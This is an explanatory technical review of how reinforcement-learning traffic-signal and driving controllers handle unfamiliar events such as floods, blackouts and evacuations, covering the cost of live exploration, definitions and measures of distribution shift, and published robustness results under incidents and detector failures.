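# Adapting learned traffic-signal and driving controllers to unfamiliar events without experimenting on real roads

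## Learned controllers and why they cannot experiment on real roads

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers have applied the method to traffic signals for about two decades, and more recently to cars. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. Engineers don't write this rule themselves, and its reliability is limited by the experience the controller was trained on.

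A blackout, a flood or an evacuation can produce traffic unlike anything in a controller's training. In principle, the controller could learn the new conditions as it learned the old ones, by trying different actions and keeping those that work, but on a real road this would mean giving drivers experimental signals during an emergency.

Most traffic signals do not learn. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using learned signal control in practice, describes the conventional methods. Fixed-time control runs a few timing plans that engineers computed from past traffic. Actuated control uses fixed rules to extend or end a green light based on the vehicles it detects. Adaptive control uses prediction and optimisation to change the timings as traffic changes, and reinforcement learning is a recent form of it.

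### One junction as a learning problem

*Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) models a real four-way junction on Kuwait's Second Ring Road in SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves every vehicle individually. The controller bases each decision on the state it observes, which consists of the number of halted vehicles and their waiting time in each lane, which green is showing, and for how long. Queue length is also the most common part of the state in the wider literature, at 38% in the survey figures that Chen and colleagues cite.

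The action is the controller's decision. Alsaqabi keeps the order of the greens fixed and lets the controller choose how long each one lasts, between 15 and 60 seconds. More often, the controller chooses which phase comes next, where a phase is a set of compatible movements that get green together. *GuideLight* (2024) describes the usual design as choosing one of eight phases and holding it for a fixed 10 seconds.

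After each decision comes the reward, a single number. Alsaqabi's is

r = 0.3 N − 0.3 Q − 0.3 W/10

where N is the number of vehicles that crossed since the last decision, Q the vehicles queueing and W their accumulated waiting time, with the last two scaled by the number of lanes. A controller that chased only the next reward would do badly, because a green that clears one queue can build another a minute later. It therefore aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

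R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and designers choose very different values. *Random Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2022) sets γ at 0.8 with a decision every 5 seconds, so a reward one minute, or twelve decisions, away counts for about 7% of an immediate one. With Alsaqabi's γ of 0.995, a reward twelve decisions away counts for 94%.

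The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Given a good Q-function the policy is simple: take the action with the highest Q. The controller starts with poor estimates and corrects them after every decision by the rule

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate. Suppose the controller rates an east–west green at −30, tries it, receives a reward of −15, and lands in a state whose best option it rates at −40. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the new evidence is worth −15 − 36 = −51, and the estimate moves from −30 to −32.1. One trial hardly shifts it. The controller has to meet similar states and try the same action many times over, and this appetite for repetition is what makes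 learning expensive on a street. (Some methods, Alsaqabi's among them, adjust the policy directly instead of reading it off a Q-function. They need a great deal of experience too.)

### How a driving policy differs

A driving policy has the same parts, with richer observations and continuous actions. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) gave their policy the image from a single forward camera and the car's speed and steering angle. The policy chose a steering angle and a target speed from continuous ranges, whereas a signal controller picks from a short list. The reward was forward speed, and it stopped when the human safety driver took over. The researchers acknowledge that this is a crude measure of good driving, because interventions become rare as the car improves, leaving the policy less and less feedback to learn from.

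Developers of commercial driving systems combine imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded human driving, with reinforcement learning and hand-written rules, and they rarely publish the proportions. Kendall and colleagues wrote in 2018 that commercial effort went largely into modular systems, with separately engineered parts for perception, mapping, planning and control, but that description is now eight years old. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a current driverless car's behaviour came from reinforcement learning, so a failure in a flood or a blackout is evidence about the whole system and only weak evidence about that method.

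Research trials are better documented. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a November 2022 test in which researchers put learned controllers on 100 vehicles on the I-24 motorway in Nashville to smooth stop-and-go traffic.

### What exploration costs at a live junction

A controller that always took the action it currently rates highest would never learn about the others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal given current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. Under the common epsilon-greedy method, the controller picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one it rates highest.

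A controller that decides every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour. If ε, the share of decisions made at random, is 10%, then 36 of them are random, which is one every 100 seconds and 864 a day. *Random Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* uses a decision every 5 seconds and an ε of 5%, which also gives 36 random decisions an hour. With eight phases, one in eight random picks will match what the controller would have chosen anyway, leaving 31 or 32 an hour that differ.

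Those rates apply near the end of training, and the rates at the start are much higher. In *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026), ε begins at 100% and falls to 10%. The controller makes a decision every 20 seconds, so practically all of the 180 decisions in the first simulated hour are random. Training runs for 500 such hours, or 90,000 decisions, and because ε never falls below 10%, at least 9,000 of them are random. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) lowers ε linearly from near 100% to 0%, so about half of all decisions during training are random.

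Alsaqabi trains a signal controller for 500,000 steps. If each step is one green plus its 3-second yellow, it lasts 18 to 63 seconds, so the training covers between three and a half months and a year of continuous traffic. A simulator uses computing time to do this, but at a real junction the public would be subject to the controller's experiments for that whole period. Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis cite economic and safety constraints as the reason for training such agents in simulation first.

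A random choice of phase at a traffic signal does its harm indirectly, through delay and confusion. It cannot show green to two crossing streams, because each phase contains only compatible movements, and designers normally keep yellow times and minimum greens out of the learner's control. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) also enforces American signal rules in some of its simulations, where the controller drops any request that the rules forbid and holds the current phase. But a random choice can still give an empty approach ten seconds of green while a full one waits and its queue grows back towards the next junction. Drivers also lose track of the sequence. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner, 2022) points out that a freely chosen phase order may confuse drivers even when the choice is efficient. In light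 traffic, this is a nuisance, but at a saturated junction each wasted green adds to the queue left by the previous one.

Cars have no safeguard like a traffic signal's table of compatible phases. Kendall and colleagues explored by adding random noise to the car's steering and speed commands. They note that noisier commands cover more situations but are harder for the safety driver to anticipate.

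### Three ways to put a policy on the road

An operator can train a policy entirely in simulation and then freeze it. Alsaqabi takes this approach, and the frozen policy uses only current observations. This avoids exposing the public to exploration, but the policy also cannot learn from what it encounters. Alsaqabi leaves sensor failures, incidents, bad weather and special events to future work.

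Controllers rarely learn only on the road, but Kendall and colleagues trained a driving policy in a small two-seater car on a 250-metre stretch of private road. An episode ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The policy began from random values, although the team had already chosen the learning algorithm's settings in a simulator. After 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres, the better version drove the route without an intervention. The team also built in an "undo" command that restored the policy to its state before an episode if the episode had ended for a reason other than bad driving, often because another driver wanted to use the road. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn a simple task quickly on a vehicle, under supervision and with encounters with other traffic excluded from its training.

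The remaining option is to pre-train in simulation and keep learning after deployment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests a version of this in which the agent learns about danger in a simulator and then explores more conservatively in the real world. According to the paper, some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly. Exploring conservatively reduces the number of experiments but doesn't eliminate them, and with ε cut to 1%, the 10-second controller still makes about 86 random choices a day.

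Sources disagree about whether learned signal control has been used on real roads. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed it, and *GuideLight* repeated the claim two years later. But Greater Manchester trialled signals from the company Vivacity Labs during the pandemic. An engineer at the city's transport authority, interviewed by Searles in *Green means go*, confirmed that the agents train in simulation before they go live, but did not say whether they keep learning afterwards. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the project reports running the system at three junctions and claims an improvement of up to 30% on existing systems. For a pilot in Cambridge, Connecting Cambridgeshire quotes the company's chief executive saying that journey times for motor traffic were similar to those under a well-tuned conventional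 system. These performance figures come from the vendor, but the trials did take place, so "largely undeployed", the wording of Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, is more accurate than "never". Researchers in 2026 still do not treat the method as ready. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) finds that several challenges remain before real-world use, and Al Rafi and colleagues list the burden of online exploration among the central obstacles.

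### What counts as live exploration

Live exploration means trying actions on a real road system when their effects are uncertain, in order to learn from the results. Several related practices also collect data from real traffic, but arguments against live exploration do not necessarily apply to them.

Passive logging records what the existing controller does and how traffic responds. It adds no risk on the road because it does not change how the signals behave. However, the log contains outcomes only for actions the controller took. If the controller never gave the side road 60 seconds of green, the log does not show what would have happened. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from such a fixed record, so it has the same limitation.

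In silent running, the new policy receives the same detector readings as the active controller and computes its own decisions, but those decisions do not control the signals. Engineers can see where the two disagree, but not what the new policy's choice would have led to, because the queues a minute later result from the active controller's decisions.

A controller can also avoid random choices by always acting on its best estimate and revising that estimate from the results. This removes deliberate experiments, but the controller still takes unintended risks, because each revision changes what the signal does and the effect is uncertain until the change is tried in traffic. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) makes a related criticism of research on moving policies between environments, which it says had not examined the safety problems that can arise when a policy first runs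 somewhere new, before it has adapted.

Trying out whole policies at a real junction would be live exploration, even if no single decision were random, because the operator would be running policies of unknown quality to find out which is good. Some methods do this in the benchmark of Al Rafi and colleagues, where a method may spend up to 100 of its 300 episodes in the environment that stands in for the real world. They run several candidate policies there and keep the one that scores best. That environment is a second simulator, so the trials affect no real traffic. On a real road, this kind of exploration might well be more dangerous than random actions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that a bad policy, coherently followed, can do more harm than scattered random actions.

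### Why an unusual event joins two safety problems

The 2016 paper treats safe exploration and robustness to distributional change as separate problems. Safe exploration is the problem of how a learner can try things without causing damage that it cannot undo. Robustness to distributional change concerns how a system behaves under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those of its training. The particular worry is that the system may perform badly while remaining confident in its estimates. Each problem can occur alone. A controller with a frozen policy never explores but can still face a flood, and one that is still learning can explore at a familiar junction on an ordinary day, when there is no shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems.

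Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* that a major concert or severe accident changes arrivals and driver behaviour, so the same signal action leads to a different next state even if the queues look familiar. The controller's learned Q-values therefore no longer match the traffic. Wang and colleagues add that a policy encounters only some of the possible situations during training but must also act in the others once it is deployed. The controller then needs new data about the effects of its actions, and the direct way to get that data is to explore.

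The usual safeguards for exploration are weaker during unfamiliar events. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests, among other safeguards, letting an agent explore freely wherever even the worst action is recoverable. A quiet junction on a Sunday morning may qualify, since the delay from a wasted green clears within a cycle or two. In an evacuation, the queue may have nowhere to go and may be holding up an ambulance. Hard-coded prohibitions work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but a flooded city is unlikely to meet either condition. The paper also considers asking a human to approve risky actions, but suggests that people probably could not keep up with their number and speed. If each junction made 36 random choices an hour, an operator in charge of fifty junctions would have to judge one every two seconds.

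The event would also be too short for the controller to learn much. In a three-hour evacuation, a controller that decides every ten seconds would make 1,080 decisions, about 0.2% of Alsaqabi's 500,000 training steps. At an exploration rate of 10%, 108 of them would be random. Starting from a trained policy reduces the amount of new data needed, but 108 random choices among eight phases would give only 13 or 14 trials of each, spread over every queue length in the evacuation.

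## What makes an event out of distribution

How an event differs from training determines whether new data would help a controller, and what kind. When a crowd leaves a stadium, far more cars than usual reach a junction that otherwise works normally, while in a flood, fewer cars than usual get through on each green. Researchers call both distribution shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the label doesn't specify what changed, so a method tested on only a few kinds of change can pass as robust to shift in general.

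### Covariate shift and concept shift

The older definitions come from prediction problems, where a program learns to infer an output Y from an input X. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines covariate shift as the case where

P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X) but P_train(Y | X) = P_test(Y | X)

Some inputs become more or less common, but each input still leads to the same outputs. In concept shift, the relationship between them changes:

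P_train(Y | X) ≠ P_test(Y | X)

For a signal controller, X is the observation, such as the queue in each lane, and Y can stand for how the traffic develops after a given green light. Suppose a new housing estate puts forty cars into a turning lane that never held more than ten in training. This is covariate shift, because a queue of forty clears just as it would have before, but the controller has never dealt with one. Taschin and colleagues describe covariate shift as a lack of data points, which more training data can fix if such data exist.

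A concert can cause concept shift because ten cars waiting on the north approach may be the whole queue on an ordinary evening but the first of a thousand when the crowd leaves. Adding concert evenings to the training data is not enough. If the controller's input is the same in both cases, it will learn a value somewhere between the two, which is wrong for both. It also needs an input that distinguishes them, such as a flag for event nights.

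The classification therefore depends on what the controller observes. If its detectors covered the stadium car park, the crowd would appear in X as an unusually large count, and the same evening would count as a covariate shift.

### Changes in the road and in the sensors

A controller also acts on the traffic it observes, so Wibowo and colleagues start from a single step of that interaction and split its probability into factors:

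p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the true state of the junction, o is what the detectors report of it, and a, s′ and r are still the action, next state and reward. They define a distribution shift as a change in this joint probability, which requires at least one of its factors to change.

Transition dynamics have changed if

p_before(s′ | s, a) ≠ p_after(s′ | s, a)

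so that the same action in the same state has different results. Suppose ten seconds of green normally releases five cars from a lane, but only two when the road is under water. The controller's estimate of what that green is worth is then too high, even if it observes the queue perfectly.

Sensor failure changes the observation mechanism:

p_before(o | s) ≠ p_after(o | s)

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) simulates failed detectors that report an empty lane even when vehicles are in it. In one setting, a working detector has a 1% chance of failing at each step and a failed one has a 5% chance of recovering, so each is out of service about a sixth of the time. The street is the same, but a reading of zero can now mean either an empty lane or a broken detector.

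The initial state can also shift. When power returns after an outage, the controller may start with long queues on every approach. Running the same policy at lower numerical precision on a cheaper computer can change which actions it picks. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library for testing robust reinforcement learning, classifies shifts differently. It adds latency, the delay between the policy's decision and its execution, and semantics, which covers changes in appearance or in the task, such as different lighting or a moved goal.

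An environment that changes over time has not shifted if the rule governing those changes stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule. A morning rush that builds up as it did in training is similar. Wibowo and colleagues also don't count gaps in a policy's experience as shifts when they result from its own behavior. Wang and colleagues note that the control strategy used in training, along with the demand pattern, largely determines which situations a policy encounters. A controller that always cleared the side road early has not encountered a long queue there. If a later update makes it wait longer, such queues will form and the policy will be unreliable in them, even though the road and its drivers have not changed.

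Knowing which factor changed is useful, but it isn't enough to predict how badly a policy will do. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse published results from CARLA, a driving simulator, for policies trained on motorways. One method, SVEA, had a return of about 90 in training and 98 after mild changes in weather and lighting, but 3.3 on road layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. Wibowo and colleagues classify both changes as initial-state shifts, so performance under one kind of initial-state shift is a poor guide to performance under another.

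An operator cannot always identify the factor from the data. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored, so it observes "left" 70% of the time in both cases. The same could happen at a junction if a technician swapped the cables of two detectors on a day when the two approaches also happened to swap their traffic. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the general problem of tracing an unknown shift to its source.

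### Rare events and impossible ones

An event may be very rare in training, or training may be unable to produce it at all. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) formally limits itself to the first case by requiring the new dynamics P to be absolutely continuous with respect to the training dynamics P₀, written P ≪ P₀. This means that any outcome with zero probability under P₀ also has zero probability under P, so a shift can make rare outcomes common but can't introduce new ones.

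Suppose a simulator includes a stadium crowd in one hour out of every thousand, on average. Over 500 hours of training, the length used in the lane-channelization study, there is a 61% chance that no crowd appears. The policy would then not have been trained on crowds, even though its simulator could produce them. Engineers can fix this by training longer or making crowds more frequent.

Running a simulator for longer does not help if it cannot generate the event. Taschin and colleagues built a synthetic training set from five traffic patterns, the busiest with 1,758 vehicles an hour. They varied each pattern as a whole by up to 20% and then each movement by up to 20%, so a training hour with more than about 2,530 vehicles had zero probability. Similarly, a simulator in which every car obeys the signals never generates a driver running a red light.

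Whether an event had zero probability in training does not determine how badly a policy will handle it. A policy trained on up to 2,530 vehicles might cope with 3,000, since the queues are only longer versions of familiar ones, and still fail when drivers ignore its signals. *Failing Loudly*, a study of shift detection, treats detecting a shift and judging how malignant it is as separate tasks. For training to cover an event, the simulator must also give it realistic consequences. If simulated cars drive through floodwater at normal speed, floods have a positive probability in training, but the policy learns nothing true about them.

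### Four test events

Four events will serve as test cases from here on.

- **Concert crowd:** demand from one approach rises to 2.5 times its normal level for two hours, as in a scenario that Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated.
- **Citywide blackout:** most signals go dark, while a few junctions continue on batteries.
- **Flooded road:** water covers one approach, slowing cars and stalling some, before anyone has put up a barrier.
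- **Evacuation with reversed lanes:** the authorities turn inbound lanes round so that they carry outbound traffic.

The table classifies these events by what they mean for a signal controller. The entries are inferences from how junctions work, and a real event could differ in the details.

| Event | Inputs | Dynamics | Other people's behaviour | Available actions | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
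| Concert crowd | Very long queues on one approach | Queues refill as they clear | More pedestrians, and drivers new to the area | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Citywide blackout | Missing or false readings | Irregular arrivals from dark junctions | Drivers negotiate priority among themselves | None where the signals are dark | More weight on emergency access |
| Flooded road | Slow or stationary cars | Fewer cars per green, longer braking | Drivers turn round or follow others into the water | Unchanged, but one green now leads into water | Keeping people out of the water comes first |
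| Evacuation with reversed lanes | Nearly all traffic in one direction, detectors misplaced | New paths through the junction | Convoys, and drivers who disregard signals | Phases no longer fit the lanes | Getting everyone out |

In Wibowo and colleagues' formula, other drivers and the water are both part of the transition dynamics. Other drivers have their own column here because they react to the signals and to each other, which makes their behaviour harder to predict than the effect of water on braking.

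Reversed lanes fit poorly into a common research framework, the contextual Markov decision process. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) defines it as a family of problems that share states and actions but vary in dynamics and rewards. If two southbound lanes carry northbound traffic, the controller's list of phases no longer describes the junction. The signal heads for those lanes face the wrong way, and a phase that was safe may give green to streams that now cross. The table of compatible movements, which normally limits the harm a bad choice can do, is also out of date.

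An event can also change the controller's goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) distinguishes domain shifts, which change the environment, from task shifts, which change the objective. Alsaqabi's reward penalises a queued car equally whichever way it is heading, but in an evacuation an operator may accept a long inbound queue to keep the outbound lanes moving. A frozen policy receives no reward while it runs, so it continues to act as it was optimised for the old objective, perhaps very competently, after the operator's priorities change.

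For a driverless car, a dark signal is a missing input, and standing water changes how the car responds to its brakes. In the evacuation, driving against the lane arrows is correct, although it was forbidden throughout training.

### Measuring shift by movement shares

Taschin and colleagues measure shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. They count the vehicles making each of the eight movements at a junction, such as a left turn from the north, and divide by the total to get each movement's share. If P is the set of shares in training and Q the set in the test, then

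D(P, Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

summed over the movements. D is zero if the shares are identical and positive otherwise. They use it as the scale for plotting the performance of MetaLight, a controller designed to adapt quickly.

A worked example uses traffic counts from one junction in Orem, Utah, with the morning peak as training data and the evening peak as test data.

| Movement | Morning vehicles | Morning share | Evening vehicles | Evening share | Term in the sum |
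|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 3.6% | 93 | 4.7% | −0.009 |
| 2 | 218 | 17.6% | 304 | 15.4% | 0.024 |
| 3 | 58 | 4.7% | 87 | 4.4% | 0.003 |
| 4 | 290 | 23.5% | 446 | 22.6% | 0.009 |
| 5 | 30 | 2.4% | 89 | 4.5% | −0.015 |
| 6 | 476 | 38.5% | 358 | 18.1% | 0.290 |
| 7 | 54 | 4.4% | 107 | 5.4% | −0.009 |
| 8 | 65 | 5.3% | 489 | 24.8% | −0.082 |
| Total | 1,236 | 100% | 1,973 | 100% | about 0.21 |

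Movement 6 dominates the result because it had a large share in the morning and lost more than half of it. Movement 8 grew more than sevenfold, a more obvious change for a controller trained on the morning, but its term is small and negative. The formula weights each movement by its share in training, so movements that were rare in training count least. With the evening as training and the morning as the test, the same counts give about 0.27.

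D gives odd results when a movement closes or a new one opens. If a flood closes a movement completely, its test share is zero and D becomes infinite, even if the movement carried only one car an hour in training. A movement that did not exist in training affects D only by reducing the other movements' test shares.

### What the measure misses

If every flow at Orem doubled, the morning total would rise from 1,236 to 2,472 vehicles, but each flow's share would stay the same, so D would be zero.

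Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, provide evidence that this omission matters. Their measure is based on the largest gap between the two distributions, but they compute it from the same kind of shares. They trained a controller on an hour with 3,978 vehicles at another Orem junction, then varied the total from 2,000 to 7,000 with the shares fixed. The proportion of vehicles that got through was highest near 4,000 and fell in both directions. The fall below 4,000 suggests that the controller was fitted to the volume it was trained on, since lighter traffic should be easier to handle. The fall above 4,000 proves little, because any controller struggles when a junction is overloaded.

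In a larger set of simulations, 500 extra vehicles an hour increased travel time by 76%, while a rise of 0.02 in the distance measure increased it by 42%. Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could withdraw the controller when the distance reaches 0.04, by which point travel time has roughly doubled. A junction with twice its normal traffic in the usual proportions would have a distance of zero, so the controller would stay in use.

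The concert crowd does change the shares, but not by much. In Rodrigues and Azevedo's base demand, about 21% of vehicles come from the north. Multiplying that flow by 2.5 raises its share to 40%, which gives

D = 0.79 ln(0.79/0.60) + 0.21 ln(0.21/0.40) ≈ 0.08

(Two groups are enough for the calculation because the movements within each group keep their relative sizes.) This is less than half the difference between an ordinary morning and evening at Orem, but in their simulation a controller that had not been trained on such surges performed significantly worse than one that had.

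Hourly counts also don't show when cars arrive within the hour. Six hundred cars arrive at ten a minute if they are spread evenly over the hour and at forty a minute if they all come within fifteen minutes, but D is the same in both cases. Tonguz and Taschin leave arrival times to future work.

D is a reasonable summary of how traffic divides between movements, but a low value is not evidence that conditions are familiar in other ways. Water on the road does not change D if the same cars make the same movements more slowly. Drivers who ignore the signals do not change it either, because a car that runs a red light counts the same as one that waited. If a blackout cuts power to the detectors, there may be no counts at all, and each movement's share of traffic is then undefined.

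### Whether the term can be defined in advance

Whether an event is out of distribution depends on which features are compared. Every day has a new date and different cars on the road, so if every difference counted, every day would be out of distribution. Someone has to choose which differences count, and that seems to require knowing in advance what will matter in an event that hasn't happened. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that its definition of dataset shift explicitly refers to a set of features. Movement shares are one such set, but they exclude most of what makes a flood dangerous.

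Researchers can define what is out of distribution in advance by choosing which contexts to leave out of training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), which is about racing unfamiliar cars in simulation, holds back a subset of contexts from training and calls those out of distribution. This definition is exact, but it works only for contexts the researchers have listed, and no one can list every emergency a city might face.

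Shift is better defined by mechanisms. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a shift as an intervention on part of a causal model of the environment. For a junction, the model would describe how cars arrive, how quickly they move off, whether drivers obey the signals, what the detectors report and which movements each phase permits. Engineers can record which of these mechanisms varied in training, over what range, and which stayed fixed. An event is out of distribution if it takes any of them outside the recorded conditions. By this definition, the colour of the cars doesn't matter because it has no effect on the queues, but water on the road does because it changes how quickly cars move off and stop.

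Applying this definition requires some knowledge of which features matter, but that knowledge is general and available beforehand. Nobody has to foresee a particular flood to know that braking depends on the road surface. The definition also suits safety decisions because an operator has to show that an event falls within the tested conditions before relying on the policy. However, some harmless events will count as out of distribution, and the operator will sometimes give up a policy that would have worked.

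The definition still fails for any mechanism the engineers left out of the model. Comparing predictions with what happens can expose some of these omissions. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, monitor prediction errors for signs that the dynamics have changed. This requires no list of causes, but the errors appear only after the event has begun.

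## How learned traffic-signal controllers perform under disruption

The concert surge in the previous calculations comes from an early study by Rodrigues and Azevedo of learned signal control under disruption. They simulated a single four-way junction in AIMSUN, a commercial traffic simulator, using detector data from a real junction on an undisturbed weekday morning. Their controller used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, to choose one of four phases every ten seconds. It trained for up to 80 four-hour episodes, and they repeated every experiment ten times.

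### Rehearsed and unrehearsed events at one junction

On the ordinary morning, average travel time was 200 seconds with the learned controller and 299 seconds with actuated control. The learned controller cut delay, the extra time compared with free-flowing traffic, by 42%. Alsaqabi reports a saving of 34% over actuated control under medium demand. The gain depends heavily on the controller's design. A second version of Rodrigues and Azevedo's controller kept the phases in a fixed order and changed their lengths by five seconds at a time. Average travel time with this version was 348 seconds, slightly longer than the 341 seconds with an optimised fixed-time plan.

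They then trained and measured the phase-choosing controller in five other scenarios. Travel times are in seconds.

| Scenario | Actuated | Learned | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 299 | 200 | 33% |
| Demand 30% lower | 171 | 165 | 3% |
| Before a concert, northbound traffic doubled | 304 | 233 | 23% |
| After a concert, traffic from the north × 2.5 | 320 | 306 | 4% |
| No traffic arriving from the east | 227 | 195 | 14% |
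| Lanes blocked for 50 m on the east approach | 322 | 250 | 22% |

In every row, the learned controller's figure is an average over its last 30 training episodes on that same scenario. Even with that training, it beat the actuated controller by only 13 seconds after a concert, which is about as much as its own runs varied. The actuated controller used the simulator's default settings, so a well-tuned one might have matched the learned controller.

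The controller did much worse in events that were missing from its training. When Rodrigues and Azevedo trained it only on ordinary mornings and then blocked the lanes, travel times almost tripled in extreme cases. The concert crowd also made its travel times very erratic. The researchers plot both results but give no averages, so it is unclear whether a controller not trained on these events typically did worse than actuated control. It must have in the extreme cases, because almost triple even the ordinary 200 seconds is far more than the 322 seconds that actuated control needed with the lanes blocked.

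Controllers that never trained on disruptions can sometimes still cope with them. In *Adaptive Coordination Offsets for Signalized Arterial Intersections using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one such agent limited the delay from midday demand surges better than the baseline did. When lanes were blocked, its delay was still lower on average, but it varied more and was sometimes worse than the baseline's. The agent adjusts offsets, the time lags between greens at neighbouring junctions. This could explain why it coped, because a badly chosen offset may do less harm than a badly chosen phase.

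Rodrigues and Azevedo conclude that controllers must be trained on demand surges, incidents and sensor failures to be robust to them. They found that a controller already trained on 40 episodes of ordinary mornings needed only a couple of episodes of the after-concert scenario to match one trained on that scenario from scratch. But each four-hour episode includes a two-hour surge, so the controller still needed about twice as much surge traffic as one concert produces.

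### Failed detectors

In the same study's tests with failed detectors, the controller's input for each phase is the longest queue among that phase's lanes, so a false zero from one lane has no effect if another lane's queue is at least as long as the failed lane's actual queue. A harder test sets a whole phase's input to zero.

Travel times during failures were much shorter when the controller was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network so that it can't rely too heavily on any one input. When individual detectors were out of service a sixth of the time, travel time was 222 seconds with dropout and 315 without. When whole phases failed instead, and each failure lasted ten times as long, travel time was 281 seconds with dropout and 437 without.

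With dropout, the learned controllers stayed below the actuated controller's 300 seconds in all six failure settings, even though the actuated controller had perfect detectors. However, these learned controllers had all trained with failing detectors. A controller trained only with working detectors became very unreliable, and Rodrigues and Azevedo found it sensitive even to small changes in its inputs.

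### Incidents across five road networks

A blocked lane can affect more traffic in a city than at a single isolated junction, because the queue can reach back into other junctions and drivers who avoid the blockage add to the traffic elsewhere. Nguyen, Rodrigues, Azevedo and colleagues built T-REX, a simulation framework, to study these effects. It covers a synthetic grid of 16 junctions and four networks modelled on the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt.

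Each training episode simulates one hour and contains two incidents. T-REX randomly chooses each incident's location, number of blocked lanes, start time and duration. Simulated drivers may hear of an incident on the radio, from roadside signs or online, or notice the delay themselves, and then decide whether to take another route. Drivers who pass the blockage slow to about 8 km/h. Nguyen and colleagues had no data on how drivers learn of incidents and respond to them, so they assumed or inferred the settings for this part of the model.

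They compared four learning methods:

- **IDQN** gives every junction its own deep Q-network, with no communication between junctions.
- **IPPO** has the same structure but adjusts each junction's policy directly.
- **MPLight** bases its decisions on pressure, the queue entering a junction minus the queue on the way out, and all junctions share one neural network.
- **FMA2C** is hierarchical, with a manager for each region that sets goals for the junctions in it.

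The simple baselines included fixed timing, random choice, max-pressure control and greedy control. Max-pressure control serves the phase with the highest pressure, and greedy control serves the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

The first experiment measured performance during training. The table gives the best average travel time in seconds among the simple baselines and among the learned methods. (The published table repeats a row label for the Ingolstadt corridor, so the entries for that network follow the reading that fits the paper's text and its later test results.)

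| Network | Junctions | Simple, no incidents | Learned, no incidents | Simple, incidents | Learned, incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 16 | 145 (greedy) | 146 (IDQN) | 161 (greedy) | 187 (MPLight) |
| Cologne corridor | 3 | 76 (fixed) | 88 (FMA2C) | 117 (fixed) | 127 (FMA2C) |
| Cologne region | 8 | 85 (greedy) | 86 (IDQN) | 93 (greedy) | 102 (IDQN) |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 7 | 80 (max-pressure) | 72 (IDQN) | 111 (max-pressure) | 103 (IDQN) |
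| Ingolstadt region | 21 | 295 (fixed) | 243 (IDQN) | 309 (fixed) | 263 (IDQN) |

On the Cologne corridor, fixed timing beat all four learned methods both without incidents (76 seconds against 88 to 115) and with them (117 seconds against 127 to 190). Cologne was the only network in which it beat all four. The existing signal plan may suit a corridor of three junctions, so the result is not clear evidence that the learned methods handle disruption badly.

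Incidents did not change which method performed best in any network. A simple method was best in three networks and a learned method in two. But incidents weakened the learned methods relative to the simple ones in every network except the Cologne corridor. On the grid, the best learned method was less than half a second slower than greedy control without incidents, and 16% slower with them.

The comparison probably makes the learned methods look better than they are, because their figures come from each method's best stretch of consecutive training episodes (ten for IDQN and MPLight, a hundred for the other two). Because incidents are random, a ten-episode stretch can look good partly because its incidents were mild.

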